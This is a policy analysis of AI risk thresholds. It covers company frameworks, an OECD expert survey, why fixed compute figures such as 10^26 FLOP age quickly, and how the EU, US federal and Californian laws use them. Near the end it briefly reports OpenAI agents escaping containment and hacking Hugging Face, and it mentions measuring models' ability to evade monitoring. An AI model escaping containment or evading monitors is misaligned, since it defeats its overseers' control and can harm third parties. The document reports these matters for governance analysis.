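The model would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, because creating a known threat is enough. A strict reader could say that it had not reached Anthropic's or Amazon's threshold, because the graduate still could not deploy the weapon. Google DeepMind would have to estimate whether the additional harm was severe. If it was, the company could count the rival's model as a reason to think that its own release would add little risk. xAI could release the model, since 3% is below its 5% limit. A cautious company might well add safeguards in every case, but only some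 frameworks would require them.

Companies also struggle to apply their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds at the time, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Later in the year, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies disclosed their doubts, which supports the case for published thresholds. But two companies with the same evidence could easily have reached different conclusions.

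Leaving thresholds to developers has therefore produced a common list of dangers and rough agreement on when biological risk becomes serious, but not comparable limits. Anthropic concedes much of this in its current policy, warning that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is good enough. Anthropic doesn't propose a measure for choosing those developers, beyond asking that smaller ones be spared unnecessary work. Heim and Koessler recommended using a compute threshold to make that choice.

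## What did the experts consulted by the OECD think of compute thresholds?

In autumn 2024, the OECD had 166 experts score 98 statements about AI thresholds. One statement was close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation that governments use training compute to pick out systems for closer examination. On average, the experts mildly agreed with the statement, but those from the private sector slightly disagreed.

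Schuett and colleagues, who published the results in August 2025, invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Respondents chose from five answers, scored from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), so an average of 1 means the typical respondent somewhat agreed. The researchers also analysed a public consultation with six open questions, which ran on the OECD's website from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and drew 45 participants.

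Neither study can explain why the OECD's pilot questionnaire had no question on compute, because organisations were already testing it in July. Preliminary results could have influenced the final version. The researchers presented them to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025), and the G7 agreed on the questionnaire by the end of that year. No document links the presentation to the final questionnaire, but the results would have given officials little reason to add a question on compute.

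### Support for harmonised thresholds

Respondents agreed, with an average score of 1.14, that countries should as far as possible set thresholds "in similar ways". This does not imply support for a shared figure, because two countries could follow the same method and arrive at different numbers. An expert could also agree with the statement while opposing compute thresholds altogether.

National limits on nuclear risk can differ widely within a common international system. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards but leaves specific thresholds to national authorities. American operators must show that the risk of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor each year, whereas the French limit is one in 100,000. British regulators rely less on numbers and judge case by case whether an operator has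 reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can.

The experts also considered harmonisation less important than whether outsiders could verify a threshold (1.56, the highest score in the survey), whether it would be updated periodically (1.47) and whether governments could enforce it (1.46). Some may have supported harmonisation mainly because the survey mentioned it. In the consultation, where participants chose what to raise, only one of the 45 called for global harmonisation.

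### Scores for training compute

Training compute was the least popular basis for a threshold, even though a compute figure ought to do well by these standards, above all because outsiders can check it. The statement that some thresholds should be defined by compute scored 0.28. The equivalent scores were 1.13 for capabilities combined with safeguards, 1.07 for estimates of risk, 1.01 for "red lines" (capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards) and 0.94 for other factors, such as the number of users.

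The same statement also divided the experts more than any other, though only narrowly. The standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, was 0.97; it would have been 1 if half the respondents had somewhat agreed and half had somewhat disagreed. The standard deviation was 0.958 on whether capability thresholds should determine when to pause development.

The survey had several more statements about compute:

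| Statement, in shortened form | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| A company that exceeds a compute threshold should assess the risks further | 0.97 |
| It should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| A company that exceeds a compute threshold should notify the government | 0.65 |
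| Scaling laws should inform compute thresholds | 0.31 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Two of these scores are hard to reconcile. Using compute thresholds to identify systems for scrutiny scored 0.68, while defining at least some thresholds by compute scored 0.28, even though anyone who wants the first must also want the second. Some respondents probably took the first to mean that governments should use compute thresholds this way if they have them at all. If so, the 0.28 score is the better guide to whether the experts wanted a compute threshold.

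The highest-scoring statement in the table began with its own justification, "Since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk", which made it easy to agree with. The result is still believable, because many participants in the consultation made the same point in their own words, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, also accept it.

The experts rejected a single compute threshold, but not necessarily one shared between countries, because the statement they disagreed with concerned the number of tiers and didn't mention countries. An expert might have disagreed because two tiers would work better, or because no compute threshold would work at all. This statement and the one about two tiers drew the most "I don't know" answers in the survey, at 12.4% and 13.7%. Governments could therefore agree on two shared tiers, such as 10^25 FLOP for notifying a regulator and 10^26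 for closer examination, without contradicting the experts, though they could not claim much support from them.

The experts also had no clear view on how to choose a figure. The idea of using scaling laws, which describe how models predictably improve as developers use more data and compute, scored only 0.31. Even the general statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges, got lukewarm support. It scored 0.62, and almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

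### The private sector's view

Respondents from the private sector gave using compute to select systems for scrutiny an average score of −0.17, compared with 0.79 from everyone else. This was the largest difference between the two groups that Schuett and colleagues report. The private-sector average is close to neutral, so it indicates a lack of enthusiasm more than outright opposition.

Private-sector respondents leaned against separate thresholds for models with openly available weights (−0.42), while other respondents mildly supported them (0.52). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33), and less worried that the limitations of today's tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (0.67 versus 1.45).

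One interpretation is that people in industry prefer thresholds that companies test for themselves to ones that outsiders can check. Another is that they know from experience how much a model can improve without extra training compute. The survey results don't show which is correct, and both may be partly right. Google and Cohere had made the second argument publicly, and both had a commercial interest in it.

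The comparison seems to have involved few people. The paper's percentages imply that about 25 of the 116 experts who completed the survey worked in the private sector, but the averages suggest that the researchers compared only 12 private-sector experts with 33 others. All five private-sector averages are exact multiples of 1/12, and all five averages for the other group are exact multiples of 1/33. With groups of that size, the private-sector average on compute would have been positive if three people had each answered one step higher on the scale.

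The paper also gives a confidence interval of −0.148 to −0.43 for the difference, which can't be right because the difference, −0.955, lies outside it. The researchers probably meant −1.48 instead of −0.148, which would put the difference exactly in the middle. The corrected interval is well below zero, so there probably was a real gap, but it could have been anywhere from less than half to about one and a half times the reported size.

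"Private sector" also covers much more than the companies that train frontier models. Respondents who agreed to be named include employees of Google, IBM and Microsoft, as well as the consultancy PwC and several small AI firms. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence of what the Seoul signatories thought.

Even so, the gap matters more for a voluntary text than for a law, because a legislature can set a compute threshold over industry's objections, while a voluntary commitment needs companies to sign it. If the gap runs in the direction the survey found, governments that wanted a compute figure in such a text would have had to seek agreement from the less willing group.

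### Who should set thresholds?

The experts were far more united against letting companies set thresholds alone. That proposal scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Letting companies set thresholds alone for now, with governments eventually taking over, scored −1.03. The experts also leaned against having governments set thresholds alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

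The Seoul commitments are close to the arrangement the experts liked least. Each company sets its own thresholds, but with outside input and in line with relevant international agreements. The word "solely" in the survey statement excludes at least some of that outside influence.

No statement in the survey exactly describes the Seoul arrangement. In the closest one, governments set the outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them, and it scored −0.03. Respondents would probably have scored the Seoul arrangement lower, because under it companies set the bounds and governments advise. They wanted input from academic institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28) and intergovernmental organisations (1.19), so adding outside advice would have pleased them, but it would not have removed their main worry, that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. That statement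 scored 1.54, the second-highest result in the survey.

The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* described voluntary company commitments such as those made in Seoul as useful but "not enforceable". Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly govern themselves, whereas in nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that their products meet the standard.

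The experts disliked company control but also had doubts about compute, so they would not necessarily have preferred a compute figure set by governments. Asking a panel to set capability thresholds instead would have been consistent with both views.

### The public consultation

The consultation gave people no list of statements to respond to, so they chose which arguments to raise, although the OECD did steer them towards compute. In the second of its six questions, the OECD asked how far compute-based thresholds were appropriate for reducing the risks of advanced AI, and in the third it asked about types of threshold "not explicitly tied to compute".

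Analysts counted the arguments in the answers. In favour of compute thresholds, 19 participants said that compute indicates a model's capabilities and so lets people assess a system before it is developed and deployed. Twelve valued compute because it is quantifiable and six because it is enforceable. Only three mentioned that outsiders can verify it, although the surveyed experts wanted that quality most. Against thresholds, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and 14 said that a threshold could quickly become outdated. Some people may appear on both sides because an answer could count under several headings.

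The participants agreed more in their conclusions than in their arguments. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds, three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it. The first group made up nearly four-fifths of these participants. This is more favourable to compute thresholds than the survey's 0.28, perhaps because the consultation allowed people to attach conditions. Nineteen participants suggested thresholds based on capabilities, and 14 suggested thresholds based on how people use a system or how many users it has.

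In a written submission, one unnamed respondent argued that compute reflects cost, so a threshold can direct regulation at well-funded developers and spare smaller ones. Another submission, *Comments of ACT*, is a one-page letter from ACT | The App Association, a trade body for small technology companies. It doesn't mention compute, although the association's members might be expected to welcome such an exemption. Instead, the association urges the OECD to follow its AI policy principles and its framework for dividing responsibility in healthcare AI among developers, distributors and users. Companies that build products on other firms' models may care more about who is responsible for what than about the size of the model.

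Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, leading figures on opposite sides of the technical debate, also took part in the consultation. Participants recommended Heim's paper with Koessler eight times and Hooker's essay seven times.

Cohere's policy paper, which draws on Hooker's essay, was cited in the consultation. It is milder than its title suggests, and recommends combining compute with other measures, much as the 26 participants did, and setting clearer rules for counting operations. It also proposes "dynamic" thresholds that would single out the models with the highest scores on regularly updated tests. Such a threshold would move with the frontier, like the scope rules in the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, but regulators could measure whether a model was above it.

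Cohere also objects that multilingual models tend to need more compute for each language they add. A shared international threshold could therefore cover a multilingual model but miss an equally capable one that works mainly in English, which would be awkward for a text meant to suit many countries.

### Who answered, and when

More than half of the experts invited to the survey did not take part, and 50 of the 166 participants did not finish it. People with strong opinions about thresholds may have been more willing to work through its 98 statements. The consultation was open to anyone, so its counts show which arguments people made but not how common each view was among the public.

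The survey is also a weak guide to opinion outside the West. About three-fifths of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The paper groups a third of respondents as "others", so its results can't show whether experts in China, for example, would accept a shared figure.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have influenced the answers. They did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and so may have implied that they were. Several terms were also ambiguous. For example, "future-proof" referred to a threshold that would be updated periodically, but respondents could have taken it to mean one that would never need updating. These two readings lead to opposite judgements of a fixed compute figure.

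Experts raised the missing question themselves when they saw the preliminary results in November 2024. According to the OECD summary, some suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises substantially above a certain value, and gave speed limits as an example. The comparison arguably supports compute thresholds more than they intended. The danger of driving increases gradually with speed, and a limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful mainly because drivers and police can both measure it. A compute threshold used to decide which models a rule covers would work in much the same way.

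The experts' answers are now more than two years old. The OECD presented the same data again in Paris on 7 February 2025, according to its *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). Few companies had put capability thresholds into practice when the experts gave them a score of 1.13, so the experts were largely judging an idea. They also answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, which could have changed their opinion of compute in either direction.

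## Would a figure agreed in 2023 or 2024 still be useful?

A shared threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably still identify the leading developers, but it would distinguish poorly between models. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the models that one leading developer released in 2026. Researchers were already arguing in 2024 about how well such figures would hold up, and there is now enough evidence to judge between their positions.

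### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler favoured compute largely because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. They also thought it hard to game, because a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold will normally get a less capable and less risky model. They knew that better algorithms would let later models do more with less compute, but thought this might weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually.

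Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research arm, made the opposing case in an essay that Cohere's policy paper summarises. She argued that a model's capability depends on much besides compute, including cleaner data, new designs and improvements after pre-training. She also argued that risk depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model, as well as on capability. Cohere contrasts compute with the birth-weight thresholds that doctors use for infants, where good evidence links the measurement to the harm.

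Some of Cohere's examples are weaker than they look. Cohere notes that Aya 23 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters, so the smaller model would have used just as much compute if it had trained on 22 times as many tokens. Cohere also mentions a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, a task that other researchers managed a year later with two cores and four graphics chips. Graphics chips do far more operations per second, so using fewer chips doesn't necessarily reduce the number of operations by the same proportion.

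The two sides disagreed mainly about how quickly compute would become a worse proxy for risk, and whether regulators could keep up by updating the threshold.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. That is twice the top of the range that the interim scientific report gave governments in May 2024, which was 1.5 to 3. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is the original amount divided by *r*^*t*. For a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, the results are:

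| Date | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| October 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

By early 2025 at the sixfold rate, or the end of that year at the threefold rate, a developer could have built a model with this capability without reaching even the EU threshold. The number of chips needed falls just as fast. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 22,000 A100 chips for 24 weeks at full theoretical speed, while one of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP would need about 100.

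These are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall more slowly or more quickly. The uncertainty also grows each year. At 1.5-fold a year, the lowest rate in the interim report, the capability would still take 3 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2026, which is 64 times the sixfold result. Officials couldn't have solved the problem in 2023 by writing a schedule of reductions into the text, because they didn't know how large the reductions should be.

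It is also unclear whether the number should fall, since Heim and Koessler note that there are reasons to raise a threshold as well as reasons to lower it. Suppose the G7 had adopted 10^25 in October 2023. To keep up with the largest training runs, which were growing about fourfold a year, it would have had to raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 by October 2026. To keep covering the same level of ability, if the compute needed to reach it fell sixfold a year, it would have had to cut the threshold to 4.6 × 10^22, nearly 14,000 times lower than the first figure.

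The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments define their scope by comparison with the most advanced models, which suits a rising threshold. But a model that could help a novice with a pathogen could still do so after newer models overtake it. Governments worried about a fixed level of danger need the falling threshold, and the number of developers above it would grow every year.

### What 10^26 would have missed

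On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan stated that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that many used "considerably less" and that the totals include training after pre-training.

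A shared threshold of 10^26 would therefore have excluded most of a leading developer's models in the third year after the code. This is strong evidence for Hooker's view that a fixed figure would soon be out of date.

The rule might still have covered some of Anthropic's models. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, pointed out in reply to backslashN that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26, and that several versions of the smaller Opus probably used less. These are guesses, and Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for one generation of Opus. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, anyone would struggle to enforce a threshold without the developers' own records.

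If Nesov is right about the largest models, the usefulness of a threshold depends largely on whether it applies to models or to developers. A rule for models would have covered Mythos and Fable but left out much of the rest, while a rule for any developer that has ever trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have covered everything Anthropic makes. The developer rule would also have suited the voluntary texts better, since they are mostly promises by organisations.

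### What 10^25 would have covered

Nobody can count all the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because several leading developers don't publish their training compute, but there were clearly very few at first. Cohere wrote in July 2024 that probably no existing model met the thresholds then in force. That same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU threshold.

Since then the frontier has moved well past the lower figure. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed American threshold of 10^25, saying it was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His figure is compatible with Kaplan's statement if he meant the very largest models. It also suggests that a threshold of 10^25 would have covered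 the leading laboratories' flagship models by a wide margin.

Further down, the threshold works less well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. On its index, a Chinese model from July 2025 called Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scores 145. Only four models released by then score higher, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3-pro, scores 149. The "A22B" in the name means that the model uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token. By the formula for training compute, it would have reached 10^25 FLOP only after training on

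10^25 ÷ (6 × 22 × 10^9) ≈ 76 trillion tokens,

which is almost five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Alibaba, its developer, would also have used some compute for later training, but the total was very likely below the EU threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B has an Epoch score of 128. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered it but probably missed a model that scores 17 points higher. That is about the difference between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Opus 4 of May 2025. Epoch's scores have error ranges of several points or more, but these are too small to explain the 17-point difference. Llama would also stay above the threshold permanently, even though much smaller models now match its score, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has a fifteenth of the parameters and scores 131.

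The rule for developers would help here too, because it would cover Alibaba if any of its other models had crossed the threshold. It would not cover a company that trains only small, efficient models, which is the kind of company a compute threshold is meant to exempt.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also show how much a model can gain after pre-training. The paper's main measure is pre-training loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any later training. It does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well.

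Radar Digital reports that three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Epoch's independent scores follow much the same pattern, with 130, 134 and 142 for the Claude models and 137 and 147 for GPT-4.5 and o3. Most of these gains must have come from later stages of training.

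Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute was sensible in 2024. The later stages of training added little compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and researchers had established scaling laws only for pre-training. But training methods were already changing. Epoch finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, the month before the Seoul summit, as it did before, and that the faster growth roughly coincides with the rise of reinforcement learning and of models trained to reason at length.

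Governments would therefore have needed to agree on a method of counting as well as a number. Otherwise, two governments could have announced the same figure in 2024 and disagreed by 2026 about which models it covered. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 under the European Commission's method, which is above the EU threshold, but 8 × 10^24 under Heim and Koessler's, which is below it.

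Counting only pre-training would also make the threshold easier to game. Kaplan warns that limiting pre-training alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which might bring its own safety risks. Kaplan was discussing limits on loss, but the warning applies equally to a compute threshold that leaves out the later stages. Cohere expected developers to find ways around compute thresholds, while Heim and Koessler thought this would be hard without ending up with a weaker model.

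Distillation is harder to deal with. In this technique, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 10^27 FLOP to train and uses 500 billion parameters for each token. The student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens that the teacher wrote:

- training the student takes 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP;
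- generating the text takes about 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because running a model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token.

The Commission's method includes the second item, but the total is still 5.6 × 10^24, well below 10^25. Much of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training run of 10^27, which the total leaves out. A regulator could add the teacher's training compute, but then every student of that teacher, however weak, would be above the threshold. A developer that used another company's model as the teacher might not know that figure.

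### Compute spent when a model is used

A model can also do more if its user lets it work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, measured this by giving AI agents different token budgets, which limit how much text they can process during a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those needed as many as 50 million.

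AISI expresses the effect as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When researchers raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens.

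None of this changes a model's training compute, and the extra computation is tiny by comparison. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 50 million tokens take about

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 10^19 FLOP,

or one-millionth of the EU threshold. A hacker can therefore get a sevenfold increase in time horizon for an amount of compute that would be lost in the rounding of any training total. The developer can't report this compute in advance either, because the people who use the model decide how much to spend.

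The effect has limits. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Larger models may also make better use of a large token budget, so training compute would still give a regulator some information. But the effect is the most difficult problem for compute thresholds, because it remains even if everyone agrees on how to count training compute and updates the figure every year.

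### Can a better rule repair the figure?

Defenders of compute thresholds have always expected regulators to revise the number. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to combine it with other measures and use it only to decide which models to examine. Each of these steps helps with some of the problems.

Lowering the threshold to account for better algorithms would bring in developers with much smaller budgets. At the 2024 rates that Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. After three years of sixfold annual improvement in algorithms, a developer could get the same capability from a run costing about $300,000 at the same rental rates. A threshold that low would cover many university groups and small firms, so regulators would lose one of the main advantages of using compute, which is that it exempts people without much money.

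Someone must also be responsible for updating the figure. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published by Public.Law, requires the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards when it does so. Even an imperfect international figure could have been useful to that review. The experts consulted by the OECD also wanted periodic updates, but neither the G7 nor the Seoul signatories had set up a body to make them.

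Combining compute with another measure may help more. Heim and Koessler suggest the number of users, which would cover a small model that became very popular, though only after release. Some American state bills use spending instead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any organisation that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

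A spending threshold has an advantage now that developers spread their compute over many runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A single run of 10^26 FLOP at 2024 prices would cost less than 1% of that quarter's spending. A threshold for a developer's total spending would have covered Anthropic throughout, however efficient its individual models became. But it would not identify which models to test, and it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply.

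The last remedy is to attach only light duties to the threshold. If crossing it means only that a developer must run some tests, it doesn't matter much that Llama 3.1 405B remains above it. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and so help better-funded laboratories, but this objection is weaker if the duties are light. However, no one would be obliged to test models that fall below the threshold.

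### Capability tests have the same kind of problem

It would be unfair to compare compute thresholds with an ideal capability test. AISI's results show that a capability score also depends on how many tokens the testers choose to allow. One recent model had a time horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. If a company's threshold was the ability to carry out a three-hour cyberattack, the model would be well below it with the lower token limit and above it with the higher one.

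The error is also growing, because newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A company that kept its testing budget fixed would underestimate both its latest model's capabilities and the speed of progress. A capability threshold therefore needs a stated token budget, which would also have to be revised.

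Developers are looking for other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Companies also calculate loss on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic prefers to combine tests of finished models with evidence of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

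Most of these measures track danger more closely than compute does, but a regulator can't use tests of a finished model to decide in advance which training runs to watch. Heim and Koessler are therefore still right in their narrowest claim, that compute is one of the few things anyone can estimate in a common unit before a model exists.

### Were the drafters right to leave it out?

A figure agreed in 2023 or 2024 would not be useful as an action threshold, the point at which developers must stop or add safeguards. The three Sonnet models gained ten points with hardly any change in pre-training loss, and AISI's agents became far more capable with no further training. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have applied to most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a lower one would have stopped models that already posed little danger compared with their rivals.

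Compute also can't determine what happens once a developer is in scope. California's law defines frontier models partly by compute. Yet when OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Whether a figure would still be useful for defining scope depends on the text and on the number. The Seoul commitments lost little by omitting one, because they name the companies they cover. The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire had no such list, and a figure could have helped them if it were used only to include developers, not to exclude them. Any developer that had trained a model above the figure would count as advanced, while those below it might still count for other reasons. The texts would then cover efficient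 models below the threshold no less than they do now, and the largest developers could not claim that the code was meant for someone else.

In that form, a threshold of 10^25 would still be useful three years later without an update. A threshold of 10^26 would have depended on whether each developer had at least one exceptionally large model. When the G7 finished its code in October 2023, 10^26 was the only figure that any member had adopted for general-purpose models.

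## Why could laws and export controls name a compute figure?

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. It can work out before training starts that it will pass the figure. If it doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can prove the breach from engineering records, without having to show that the model is dangerous. Because legislators attach penalties to their rules, they need developers to know in advance when a rule applies and regulators to be able to prove a breach.

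The table compares five legal texts that contain a compute figure. The EU, Californian and South Korean rules are in force, New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and President Trump revoked the federal order in January 2025.

| Law | Figure, in operations | What follows from crossing it | Other conditions | Who may change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Provider can rebut the presumption; Commission can designate models below the figure | The Commission, by delegated act |
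| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | None on revenue or users | The Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties and the penalties | The legislature, with yearly official advice |
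| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Same revenue test; some link to New York | The legislature, with yearly official advice |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | Risk management, user protection and reports to the ministry | Model must also be state of the art and meet a risk criterion | The government, by amending the decree |

### The EU's rebuttable presumption

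Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as shown by benchmarks and other technical tools. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its provider shows otherwise. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case. The Commission can still designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but it has to justify the decision using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

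A provider that contests the presumption must rely on evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Meta could try this for Llama 3.1 405B, since much smaller models now match it. The option to rebut makes a crude figure more tolerable, because a large but unremarkable model can be exempted. It doesn't help with small, dangerous models, which the Commission has to designate itself.

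The Commission's guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers of such models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright.

Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 or learning that they will. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that under the Act's recitals, providers should know this before training ends, because large training runs take considerable planning.

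The legislators expected to change the number. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold" and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows that the rules on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the figure of 10^25 stayed in force.

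The penalties took effect later than the duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

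Even in the EU AI Act, the compute figure is easier to state than to enforce. The counting method comes from the Commission's guidelines, which its *General FAQ* describes as not legally binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also relies heavily on information from providers. In November 2026, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

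### The federal order

Executive Order 14110 used compute only to decide who had to give the government information, and it did not limit what a company could train or release. According to Heim and Koessler, companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report current and planned training, explain how they protected their models' weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

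For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the figure was 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general figure. This is presumably because these models tend to be much smaller than language models, while their subject is closer to biological weapons. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. That is ten times the biological figure but 1% of the general one. A single figure for all models would have either missed ESM3 or covered many harmless chatbots.

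Both figures were meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which Biden's order required the Secretary to update regularly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Trump could remove the figure without Congress because Biden had set it by executive order.

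### California, New York and Illinois

The figure reappeared in California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase also found in the revoked order. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute, even if it never finishes the run.

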